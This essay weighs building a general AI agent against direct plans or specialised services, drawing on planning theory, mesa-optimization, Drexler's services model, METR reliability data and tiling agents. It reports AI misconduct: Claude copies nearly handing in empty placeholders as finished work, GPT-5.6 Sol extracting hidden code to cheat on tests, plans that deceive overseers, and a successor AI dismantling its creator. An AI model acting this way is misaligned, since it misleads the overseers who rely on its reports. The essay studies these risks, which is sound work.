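The example makes observation look more useful than it is, because its fixed plan is not the best one available. Three attempts to build, without a moat, succeed 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the time, which is more often than either of the first two plans. Someone who watches the results can stop once the castle is up, which reduces the average number of attempts from three to about 2.3 but doesn't raise the chance of success when only three actions are available. The looping version is a single rule, "keep building until the castle stands", and takes four attempts on average. A very simple controller could follow this rule, even though it depends entirely on feedback.

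Observation matters more when the same action helps in one situation and does harm in another. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) examines how hard it is to find out whether any plan is certain to reach a goal. If the starting situation is known and every action has a predictable result, a fixed sequence of actions is enough. If there is uncertainty and nothing can be observed, the plan is still a fixed sequence, but it has to work in every possible situation. For example, a person in a dark corridor can reach the left end by taking enough steps to the left, wherever they started.

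Such plans can be very long. With *n* yes-or-no facts, the world can be in 2ⁿ states. A planner that can't rely on observations has to keep track of the set of states that are still possible, and there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ such sets. Four facts give 16 states and 65,536 sets. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and the number of sets has 309 digits.

Rintanen shows that when actions have unpredictable results, the time needed to determine whether a plan exists can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, even if the plan can use complete observations. Without observations, the memory needed can grow exponentially, which is probably worse. The problem is hardest with partial observations, because the planner has to allow for both different possible observations and uncertainty about the current state. The time can then grow as the exponential of an exponential. These are worst cases,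 and many practical problems are far easier. Still, most tasks outside games offer only partial observations, so a planner has a good reason to leave some decisions until the task is under way.

Littman and colleagues point out that in some problems the only plans that work are exponentially large, so nobody could write them down. They therefore study plans that are about as short as the problem's description. In the worst case, finding a short branching plan is about as hard as finding a short fixed one. Loops can make a plan much shorter, but finding a short looping plan is probably harder, and so is working out how likely a given looping plan is to succeed.

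### Short to write and expensive to run

Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, prove that a plan can be much shorter if some of the reasoning takes place while it runs. They compare standard plans, which branch only on the latest observation, with knowledge-based programs, which can branch on anything that follows from what is known so far. Whatever runs a knowledge-based program therefore has to make deductions along the way.

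Suppose a machine has three parts. The first works only if the other two both work, and at least one of those two is broken. For each part in turn, the knowledge-based program tests the part if its condition is unknown, then repairs it if it is known to be broken. The first part must be broken, so the program repairs it without testing it. It then tests the second part. If that one works, the third must be broken and needs no test. A standard plan has to spell out these conclusions as separate branches.

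Every knowledge-based program has an equivalent standard plan, but Lang and Zanuttini prove that the standard plan can be exponentially longer. One of their proofs uses a short program that runs for 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps, where *n* sets the size of the problem. This is about 4.3 billion steps for *n* = 5. No similarly short standard plan can run for that long and then stop. Program length is therefore a very poor guide to running time.

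The plan "Build an agent that does X" takes one line to write, whether X is heating an office or curing cancer. If a language model kept an office at 20 degrees by deciding once a minute whether the heating should be on, at one cent per decision, it would cost $5,256 a year. A thermostat makes the same decisions for almost nothing, but a description of how to build one would be much longer than the instruction to the agent. An argument that weights plans by length, as Bensinger's thought experiment does, doesn't account for this difference in running costs. It might show that agent-building plans are common among short plans, but not that they cost the least.

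The instruction is also short only because a suitable model already exists. In 1998, the same line would have described a research programme that nobody knew how to complete. Today it can refer to a model, and the length of the plan leaves out that model's billions of parameters, just as *F* in the break-even formula leaves out the cost of training them.

### When training produces a search

A similar argument in machine learning is about what training will produce, and researchers have since been able to check parts of it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a model that searches for good actions itself instead of relying on stored responses. They called such a model a "mesa-optimizer".

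Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for such rules, but searching through possible moves with the help of rules of thumb works well in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues also give the example of a long maze, where listing every turn takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes. A training process that favours short programs might therefore find the general method even if it only ever used one maze.

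They illustrate the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose training supplies a total of *P* bits of optimisation, a measure of how far it narrows down the possible behaviours, and the model will face *N* situations that each need a different response. A search that contributes *x* bits in every situation takes *f(x)* bits of training to produce. Training divides the rest among the stored responses, so the total for each situation is

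**(P − f(x)) / N + x.**

For example, let *P* be 1,000 and let each bit of search take 10 bits of training. With five situations, stored responses provide 200 bits for each situation, while putting all the training into search provides 100. With twenty situations, stored responses provide 50 bits for each, and search still provides 100. Search is better whenever there are more than ten situations, because the model can reuse it in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. One is that no two situations can share a response, although most situations on the delivery round could.

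They also expected a penalty on program length to favour search and a penalty on running time to favour stored responses. So, as with plans, the outcome depends on whether length or running time is penalised.

In 2019 all of this was theory, and Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in more advanced systems. The best evidence since then comes from games. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The network learned by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. They found that it stores future moves in particular channels of its internal state, extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and drops routes that run into obstacles. When they erased what 37 of these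 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 channels that do not store routes.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) tested a Sokoban agent on levels where, partway through, new walls appeared and blocked the obvious route, or existing walls disappeared and opened a better one. These levels are the closest match to tasks that don't follow a script. The researchers regard the way the agent's internal plans formed in them as further evidence of search.

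The results for chess are more mixed. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines search with learned habits. Jenner and colleagues had shown that it represents future moves and uses them in choosing the next one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) then examined 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first partway through its calculation but finally chose another. The look-ahead was still working in these positions, but a learned preference for safe play often overrode it. When steered away from that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

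These findings support the argument that varied situations favour search over stored responses. They give much weaker support to the claim about general agents, because the Sokoban network can only plan moves in Sokoban. Hubinger and colleagues were also writing about training rather than an intelligent planner choosing to create another agent, though they thought some of their reasoning would apply to that case too.

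### From a thermostat to a research project

A task may need constant feedback without needing a general agent. Whether it needs one depends on how varied the surprises are and whether someone can say in advance what kinds to expect.

An office thermostat, at the simple end of the scale, might turn the heating on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. It registers an open window, a cold night or a room full of people only as a change in temperature, so two responses are enough. Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses a thermostat as an example of adding some optimisation to the world without creating a complete new agent. The rule fails when the boiler breaks, because the thermostat keeps signalling for heat that the boiler can't supply. The office then needs someone to phone for a repair more than it needs a general agent.

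A narrow program can handle a task with a huge number of branches, so the number alone is not a reason to build a general agent. A chess program faces more situations than anyone could list, far more than the 3.5 billion branches counted earlier. One narrow method is still enough, because the rules never change, every piece is visible, and the program can work out all the legal moves.

A delivery robot works in a less orderly environment. Fixed rules can cover common surprises, such as a parked bicycle or a closed pavement, by making the robot stop, wait or go around. These rules don't cover a customer who has moved to a different entrance, or a neighbour who offers to take the parcel. The robot can then stop and call a human operator, a useful rule because it covers situations nobody foresaw.

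The cost of having robots call a human operator when their rules fail depends on how often they call. Suppose each robot meets 40 surprises a day and its rules handle 98% of them, which leaves 0.8 calls a day. If each call takes five minutes and calls never overlap, one operator can handle 96 calls in an eight-hour shift, enough for 120 robots. An operator who costs $240 a day then adds $2 per robot. If the rules handle only 80% of the surprises, each robot makes eight calls a day, the operator can handle only 12 robots, and the cost rises to $20 per robot. A general agent that replaced the operator and made equally good decisions would have to cost less than $2 per robot per day in the first case and less than $20 in the second.

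A year-long research project, such as finding out whether a new material can survive ten years in seawater, is at the far end of the scale. It can still be a bounded task, with a budget, a deadline and a final report. But an early result may show that the test is misleading, or that a different property of the material matters more. A rule can only refer to things its author thought of measuring, and part of the work here is finding out what to measure. A rule to stop and ask a person would apply so often that the person would be running the project.

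Rintanen and Littman and colleagues assume that the planner starts with a complete list of the relevant facts and available actions, so their planning results don't help with tasks where nobody can write that list. The need for a general decision-maker is clearest in those tasks, because a narrow controller or search program may be enough when the list exists, even if the number of branches is astronomical. But people already do this kind of work, so building an agent still has to be a better plan than hiring a good researcher and letting her consult the planner whenever she gets stuck.

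## Whether specialised services make the agent unnecessary

A researcher who consults a planner when she gets stuck could also consult separate systems for searching the literature, designing experiments and analysing the results. If enough of these systems exist, her project may never need a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies this idea to advanced AI as a whole. Drexler wrote the report partly in response to his colleague Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the single powerful agent the standard picture of where AI was heading.

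### From research and development to services

Drexler begins with the tasks people do to make AI, such as designing networks, collecting data, writing training methods, testing the results and releasing a product. If AI gradually automates human tasks in general, he argues, it will gradually automate these as well. He could already point to programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

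Drexler treats this work as a set of *services*, AI systems that each perform one kind of task on request, within set limits of time and resources. One service interprets what the client wants, and others suggest a design, build it, test it and monitor it in use. Together they form a service that makes new services. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile. When a task falls in a gap between tiles, a development service makes a new tile, so the first request for that task takes longer. The tiles can eventually cover any task, without any one service having to perform them all. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services.

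Agents are one product among many in this picture. A client can order a system that drives a car, but the services that build the system don't have to be agents, and the system doesn't have to improve itself. Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher, describes the report's core idea in a summary of the same title as looking at how people will develop general intelligence, instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point.

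The agent Drexler considers unnecessary is more extreme than the general agent in the agent-building claim. His "AGI agent" (for artificial general intelligence) modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. An agent that chose its own steps to get one order of paperclips delivered and then shut down could count as a service in his scheme. So even if he is right, a planner might still propose building such an agent.

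### "No compelling value"

Drexler argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", because people want AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and services can do all of it. He says "comprehensive" in his model means the same as "general" in AGI, so anyone who says an agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or thinks it can't be built. Even if he is right, services might do these tasks more slowly or at a higher price than an agent would.

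His other reasons bear more directly on price and quality. An agent that can do everything must have all the services' abilities and some way of coordinating them. Putting these inside one system hides the complexity without reducing it. Separate services are easier to test and reuse, and a client can ask several of them for competing proposals and have others look for faults. Specialisation is also useful in human organisations, which would gain little from merging the daily work of organic chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers.

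Drexler also disputes the common assumption that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. Optimising a car for racing makes it useless for carrying a load of passengers. Similarly, optimising a translation service for quality and efficiency would remove any computation it spent on other things. This argument holds only if the score includes the resources a service uses, so it doesn't apply to a planner whose score omits them.

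In terms of the plan score, Drexler claims that services are as likely to succeed as the agent (they have the same *s*), cost less, and are easier to get approved.

### A vaccine made by services

Writers on AI risk have illustrated the danger of a powerful agent with a system that is told to cure cancer and steals resources or kidnaps test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody would treat biomedical research as a single task for a single system, since developing even one treatment requires many separate kinds of expertise.

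Designing and testing a vaccine is a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a health agency wants a vaccine candidate that passes a first small trial in people, within two years and for at most $25 million. The work might divide as follows, using invented figures.

| Stage | Work | Limits | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Search published research for parts of the virus to aim at | 2 weeks, $50,000 | 5 ranked targets |
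| Design | Generate candidates and score them in simulation | 4 weeks, $200,000 | 200 candidates |
| Criticism | Look for reasons why each candidate would fail | 1 week, $50,000 | 20 candidates |
| Laboratory | Test the candidates on cells and animals | 26 weeks, $4 million | 1 candidate and a full set of results |
| Trial plan | Draft the rules of the trial for regulators | 4 weeks, $100,000 | An approved plan |
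| Trial | Help doctors monitor the volunteers | 52 weeks, $15 million | A final report |

The project takes 89 weeks and costs $19.4 million, and no stage gains from money or time beyond its own limits. The design stage resembles one that Drexler sketches for engineering. A conversational system works out what the client wants, another turns that into a technical specification, and the core of the process generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. The agency can use separate critics to check the designers, as long as the critics score well by finding real faults.

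People make the decisions between stages. Suppose there are 60 such decisions and each delays the project by a day, adding about 10% to the 89 weeks. Drexler notes that in medicine, law and regulation often require human oversight, which makes it part of the task. If 20 of the decisions need a person's signature, an agent that made the rest instantly would save at most 40 days, worth $2 million at $50,000 a day. But the agency could instead have people on call to answer within an hour, which would cut the 40 days to less than two and remove most of the agent's advantage.

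The plan is in more trouble if all 20 candidates fail in the laboratory. The target may have been wrong or the animal test misleading, and choosing what to do next requires understanding the whole project, which none of the six stages requires. The agency could ask its own scientists to choose, or order another service to do it. Much of the dispute about Drexler's model is about this coordinating job.

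### Choosing what to look at next

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues that agents will outperform tools. One reason is speed. In high-frequency trading, an excellent tip about which share to buy is useless if it expires before anyone can read it. The other is that agents can become more intelligent by choosing which examples to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next.

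Such choices can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the vaccine has 1,024 possible doses, only the highest is known to work, and each test shows whether a particular dose is enough. Someone who has to order all the tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding the lowest dose that works, while someone who picks each test after seeing the last result needs only 10, because each test can halve the remaining range.

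Gwern is right about the advantage, but getting it takes very little agency. The rule "test the middle of the remaining range" fits on one line and can only find doses. Drexler's automated searches for network designs also use earlier results to choose what to try next, and each can stop once it has delivered a design. Scott Alexander (2019), in a *Book Review* of the report, asks whether this still works at higher levels, where a system might have to decide which books to read, whose advice to seek or which part of a problem to tackle first. Making those choices well may require general judgement, which a one-line rule lacks.

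Drexler concedes that people will hand quick tactical decisions to AI, as in trading and missile defence. He expects them to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Richard Ngo is less confident in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thinks a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice. The history of chess supports him, since teams of a person and a program were competitive for about a decade before the person became mostly a liability. But chess differs from work such as medicine, which involves regulators and patients and where people can disagree about what counts as success.

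### Tasks that resist division

Ngo also doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He can't see how several services would share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding to one that wrote essays.

He accepts that a capable AI may have parts, but he objects to making people specify what each part does and how the parts communicate, because training a whole system at once usually produces better arrangements than people can design. He adds that if any useful part of a system counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination would be dangerous in all the standard ways.

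Drexler argues that even seemingly indivisible tasks lead to a division of labour, and cites a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of text, and a managing component learned which to use for each fragment of a sentence. But nobody assigned the experts their specialities, which Drexler calls peculiar, so the example supports Ngo's view at least as well as Drexler's.

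A planner can settle the question task by task. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, dividing the work among several agents greatly improved results in financial analysis and greatly worsened them in Minecraft. Writing an essay about someone else's theory is closer to Minecraft, but the vaccine project is closer to financial analysis, because the laboratory needs a list of candidates and doesn't need to know how the designer thought of them.

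### One general learner or many narrow ones

People use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Ngo infers that if many services need similar abilities, it would be more efficient to combine them in a single system, especially one that could learn new tasks as quickly as a person. He thinks this system would be the kind of AGI that people worry about, rather than a service.

To put numbers on the first half of this argument, suppose a narrow system costs $2 million to develop, while a general model costs $200 million plus $100,000 to adapt to each job. For *N* jobs, the general model is cheaper when 200 + 0.1*N* < 2*N*, in millions of dollars, which is true when there are at least 106 jobs. For 1,000 jobs, the narrow systems cost $2 billion and the general model $300 million. Drexler wants services to cover everything, so *N* in his model is very large, which strengthens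 the case for a general learner.

The second half of Ngo's argument doesn't follow, because the $200 million pays for a model, not an agent. The health agency could use the same model to search the literature, criticise the designs and draft the trial plan, with different instructions, tools and spending limits for each task. Drexler made this point in 2023, when he reassessed his report in light of language models. He wrote that general capabilities can support focused roles, and that developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions.

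Alexander worried that a system able to reason about many domains might have to learn by acting in simulated worlds, somewhat as humans evolved, and might acquire agent-like drives as a result. By 2023, language models had learned a great deal about the world from text and relatively little through action, and Drexler thought this lessened the concern. This evidence may be less reassuring now that developers also use trial and error to train models for long tasks.

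Small specialised models are still useful when the same job comes up very often. Drexler pointed to research from 2023 in which much smaller models, trained for particular tasks, did better than large language models. If training a small model costs $5,000, and each use then costs 0.1 cents instead of 2 cents for the large one, the small model pays for itself after about 263,000 uses. A translation company might reach that number quickly, but the vaccine project probably wouldn't, and an order of paperclips certainly wouldn't. A general model in a limited role therefore suits a bounded task better, though neither side of the 2019 debate made that combination central to its case.

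This complicates the argument for both sides, because the same model makes both services and agents cheap. Once the agency is renting a model to criticise vaccine designs, it needs only a short script to have that model run the project.

### Where an open-ended agent pays

The best commercial case for a general agent is the goal of making as much profit as possible, from any line of business, for as long as possible. This goal has no last task, so the cost of building the agent can be spread over an unlimited number of opportunities. Each opportunity may differ from the one before, which makes it hard to specify specialised services in advance. Profits can also pay for more computing power or more agents.

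Drexler acknowledges that people may well build "money-maximizers" and says they pose particularly difficult problems. Ngo expects companies to combine their narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

Services could do some of this work. A trading firm could finish all of a system's training and make the strategic choices before switching it on, then let it react only to patterns in prices. A separate development process, with people involved, could improve the system later. But somebody who owns a whole company, or shares in a hundred companies, can't supervise every decision and tends to reward whatever raises profits. Drexler notes that human organisations using services would still have reasons to pursue resources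 and influence, even if no individual service did.

For a bounded task, the same considerations count against building a general agent. If someone needs to raise $10,000 by Friday, selling a car may be enough. The danger is that a company gives its planner a bounded task but judges the planner by the company's unlimited goal.

### An agent under another name

Drexler says that even if services can be combined to do anything, the combination need not be an agent. Economists often describe a rational agent as maximising a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning each a number, but there is no standard way to add up the utility functions of several agents. A group of rational agents may therefore not maximise any utility function. A client can also set the members against one another, as the health agency does with its designers and critics. Describing the designers and critics as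 a single agent would leave out this opposition, which is the reason for having both.

This shows that a collection of services need not be an agent, but not that a useful collection would avoid being one. Drexler agrees that people could combine services into a unified AGI and that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. Ngo focuses on the service that would combine the others. To do arbitrary tasks well, this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, skill at planning and enough time to complete long projects. If it also had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well the divided system would perform.

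In the discussion under his summary, Shah proposed dividing the work between two services. A plan maker thinks for an hour and writes a plan for a long task, and a plan executor takes the unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Each is bounded, though together they can do almost anything. Shah first said that the combination would not seek resources or resist interference in the way people fear agents would. Another participant asked why a bounded service, told to plan a cure for cancer, couldn't write a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might stop it. Shah conceded that he had said the wrong thing, since the plan could include those steps even if the service that wrote it had no such aims. He still thought the problem was easier to handle with these services, partly because people can read a plan before anything happens, but he couldn't fully explain why.

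The participant's question has the same form as Armstrong's answer to "do X and stop", which was that limiting the planner does not limit what the plan contains. Veedrac's script is also a plan maker connected to an executor, with no person in between.

Whether a set of services counts as a general agent depends on what coordinates them. If the agency's scientists choose each next stage of the vaccine project, or a fixed rule moves the candidates from one stage to the next, the set is not a general agent, however capable the parts are. But if a coordinating service decides on its own whether to change the target, repeat the animal tests or hire another laboratory, the whole system is a general agent. The limits on each part still restrict how much the whole system can spend and how long it can run. Drexler's model is therefore an alternative to the agent only where people or fixed rules can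 coordinate the services at an acceptable cost.

### The forecast and what happened

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI released its first paper on the language model GPT-2. In a 2023 reassessment, he thought his abstract model fitted the present quite well, even though language models were nothing like what he had anticipated.

The forecast of specialised systems was the least accurate. In 2019, Drexler wrote that it was hard to imagine what it "could even mean" for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. In his review, Alexander wrote that asking a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket would be like asking Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. People now ask the same model for campaign advice and engineering help. By 2023, Drexler had accepted that one technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions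 and write code. He also accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, though he didn't think it was decisive.

He was more accurate about how people would use AI. In 2023, most people used language models as services that responded to a request and then stopped. Developers also used models to produce training data and feedback for other models, an early form of the automated research he had described. A model with very broad knowledge could still do one limited job at a time, as he had said translation systems would.

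Drexler's view of the incentives looks weaker. In the report, he calls the incentives to build risky self-transforming agents "remarkably small", but he also predicts that people will probably build AGI unless someone prevents it, because so many dream of doing so. Alexander expected pressure to build agents if services were less effective, and admitted that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. In 2023, Drexler still saw no persuasive argument for powerful unified agents, but he thought that language models might have made them easier to build and that somebody was likely to do so.

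Companies can use many agents without proving Drexler wrong, because an agent that handles insurance claims within set limits is one of the services he predicted.

The port of Bun shows how the two pictures have merged. It used separate writers and critics with a person in charge, much as he described, but the writers and critics were all copies of one general model. At Azure, the agents worked rather like his development services, producing narrow workflows for recurring kinds of incident.

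## Whether the agent endangers the task it was built for

If Sumner had not been watching the port of Bun, some copies of Claude might have handed in empty placeholders as finished work. So even a planner that ranks plans only by *s*, the chance that the plan works, has a reason to avoid agents. An agent may lower *s* by failing, drifting to another goal, or doing something that makes a supplier or a bank stop the whole job.

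### Being able to do the job and staying on it

Suppose a direct plan succeeds 90% of the time. An agent is able to do the task 98% of the time, but keeps pursuing it only 90% of the time. If the two are independent, the agent succeeds 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of the time, so the direct plan is more likely to succeed even though the agent is more capable. For the agent to do better than the direct plan, it would have to keep pursuing the task more than 0.90 / 0.98, or about 91.8%, of the time.

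The threshold rises as the task gets easier. If the direct plan works 60% of the time, the agent only has to stay on the task a little over 61% of the time to do better, but if the direct plan works 99% of the time, the agent does worse even if it never drifts. The objection is therefore much stronger for paperclip orders than for curing cancer.

Outside reactions can also lower the agent's chance of success. Suppose the agent stays on the job 95% of the time, but the bank has a 3% chance of noticing a burst of odd orders and freezing the card. The agent then succeeds 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 90.3% of the time, which makes it barely the better plan, and a 4% chance of a frozen card would make it the worse one.

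An agent is less likely to drift from its task if the task is short. If it has a 1% chance of drifting in each hour of work, it has a 92.3% chance of still being on task after eight hours and a 91.4% chance after nine, so it passes the 91.8% test for a job of up to eight hours. Critics usually cite a limit on how long the agent runs as a reason not to build it, but that limit also makes the agent easier to trust.

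If there is time for a second attempt, trying the direct plan first and the agent only if that fails works 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.882 = 98.8% of the time, assuming independent failures. Starting with the agent gives the same figure as long as its failures do no damage. But if an agent that drifts spends the budget or gets the account closed, the direct plan can rescue only the 1.8% of cases in which the agent stays on the task and fails, and the total falls to 0.882 + 0.018 × 0.90 = 89.8%. In that case the agent is much more useful as a backup than as the first attempt, although a second direct attempt would be a slightly better backup, at 99%.

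### What METR measures

The best-known measurements of agents' reliability come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models at the time, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

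METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. An agent attempts each of more than a hundred software tasks six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

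The 50% and 80% horizons are not enough for a planner whose direct plan already works 90% of the time. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 16 hours and an 80% chance on tasks that take 4 hours. On a curve of this kind, its odds of success are then inversely proportional to the length of the task: 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, so the agent would match the direct plan on tasks of 16 / 9 hours, or about 1 hour 47 minutes. It would match a direct plan that works 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes.

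Those horizons are round numbers, but they are plausible. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. When METR added that model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The ten-minute figure deserves much less trust. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also be wrong, because it assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption in a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks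 taking 30. An agent that falls short of 99% on half-hour jobs would therefore probably do little better on ten-minute ones.

The averages also don't show how much results vary between tasks. METR found that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A planner that can safely try the agent on the intended task a few times will probably learn more from that than from any published time horizon.

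METR acknowledges the other weaknesses. Its tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have success criteria that a computer can check. The people who set the times had little background on each task, like a new hire, so someone who knew the project would often be faster. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The estimates are fairly stable, though. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

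Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. For the planner, these are cases in which a plainly capable agent didn't do its task.

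METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

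### Reliability at work

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own research, which is closer to ordinary work than a benchmark is. According to Naam, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gave the first detailed figures from inside an AI company on how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. The figures covered January to July.

In a November update, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The kind of work made at least as much difference as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

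By these figures, an agent working alone on a half-day research task would be less likely to succeed than almost any direct plan that already works well. Compared with a direct plan that succeeds a third of the time, the agent would do better on the shorter tasks but only slightly better on the longer ones. The rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, so a planner should not rely on them for long.

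Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. By his count, estimates based on METR's horizons are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. Some gap is expected because METR times people who are new to a task, while company researchers know their own projects. Naam says the expected gap was at most about tenfold, so much of the difference remains unexplained.

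None of these sources separates failures where the agent couldn't do the job from failures where it did something else, so neither the 98% nor the 90% in the calculation can be compared with a measured rate. METR's checks for cheating come closest to measuring how often an agent does something else.

### Trusting a more capable successor

A planner can judge an existing agent by its record, but an agent more capable than any yet tested has no record, and the planner cannot work through its decisions in advance either. Someone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves. This point goes back to the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge.

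The outcome of an agent's actions may be predictable even when the actions themselves are not. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves, but they knew how it chose them and had reason to expect good ones. A planner likewise has to reason from how the agent makes decisions to what those decisions will achieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) tried to make this kind of trust precise in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A tiling agent is one that would approve the building of agents much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. As the reference entry *Tiling agents* puts the problem, the original agent needs some way to trust that later ones keep similar goals. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action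 serves its goal. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The first agent considers building a second one with the same axioms, the same goal and the same rule for acting.
2. It can prove that the second agent will act only after finding a proof that the action serves the goal.
3. It can't foresee which action that will be, so it needs the general principle that whatever these axioms prove is true.
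4. The axioms cannot supply this principle, because of a result that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Löb's theorem applies to any system of axioms *T* strong enough for ordinary arithmetic: if *T* proves "if *T* proves P, then P", then *T* proves P. So *T* can show that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement. The first agent would therefore have to prove for itself that each action the second might take is good, which defeats the purpose of delegating. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, means that the first agent can't certify the second's reasoning from within the same axioms, even if that reasoning is sound.

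The problem has partial solutions. One is to give the successor slightly weaker axioms, which the first agent's stronger axioms can prove reliable, but each generation is then weaker than the last, until no further weakening is possible. Another, called *parametric polymorphism*, puts an unspecified number into the proofs and lowers it by one with each handover, so every generation can use the same rules. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how to extend such methods properly to agents that reason with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, made progress on a related problem. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and an agent using it comes to trust its own future estimates, but this does not yet show how it could trust a different agent.

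The Löbian obstacle is much less serious for a bounded task than for a system that needs guarantees over an endless series of successors. Handing over the task once requires only one step down in the strength of the axioms, and the plan can forbid the agent from building further agents. More importantly, the planner has to know whether the agent will keep working on the task more than 91.8% of the time, and it can estimate that without a proof.

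### Why an AI might decline to build a better one

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib makes the objection without formal logic. The usual arguments for fearing advanced AI are that goals and abilities can vary independently, that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and protect itself, and that nobody knows how to give a capable system exactly the right goal. Salib points out that these arguments apply equally when the builder is an AI. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand, meaning that a capable system pursuing a goal would act as if it feared a stronger rival.

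In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful one to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the new system the paperclip goal may not help, because the two systems would compete if each got credit only for the clips it made itself.

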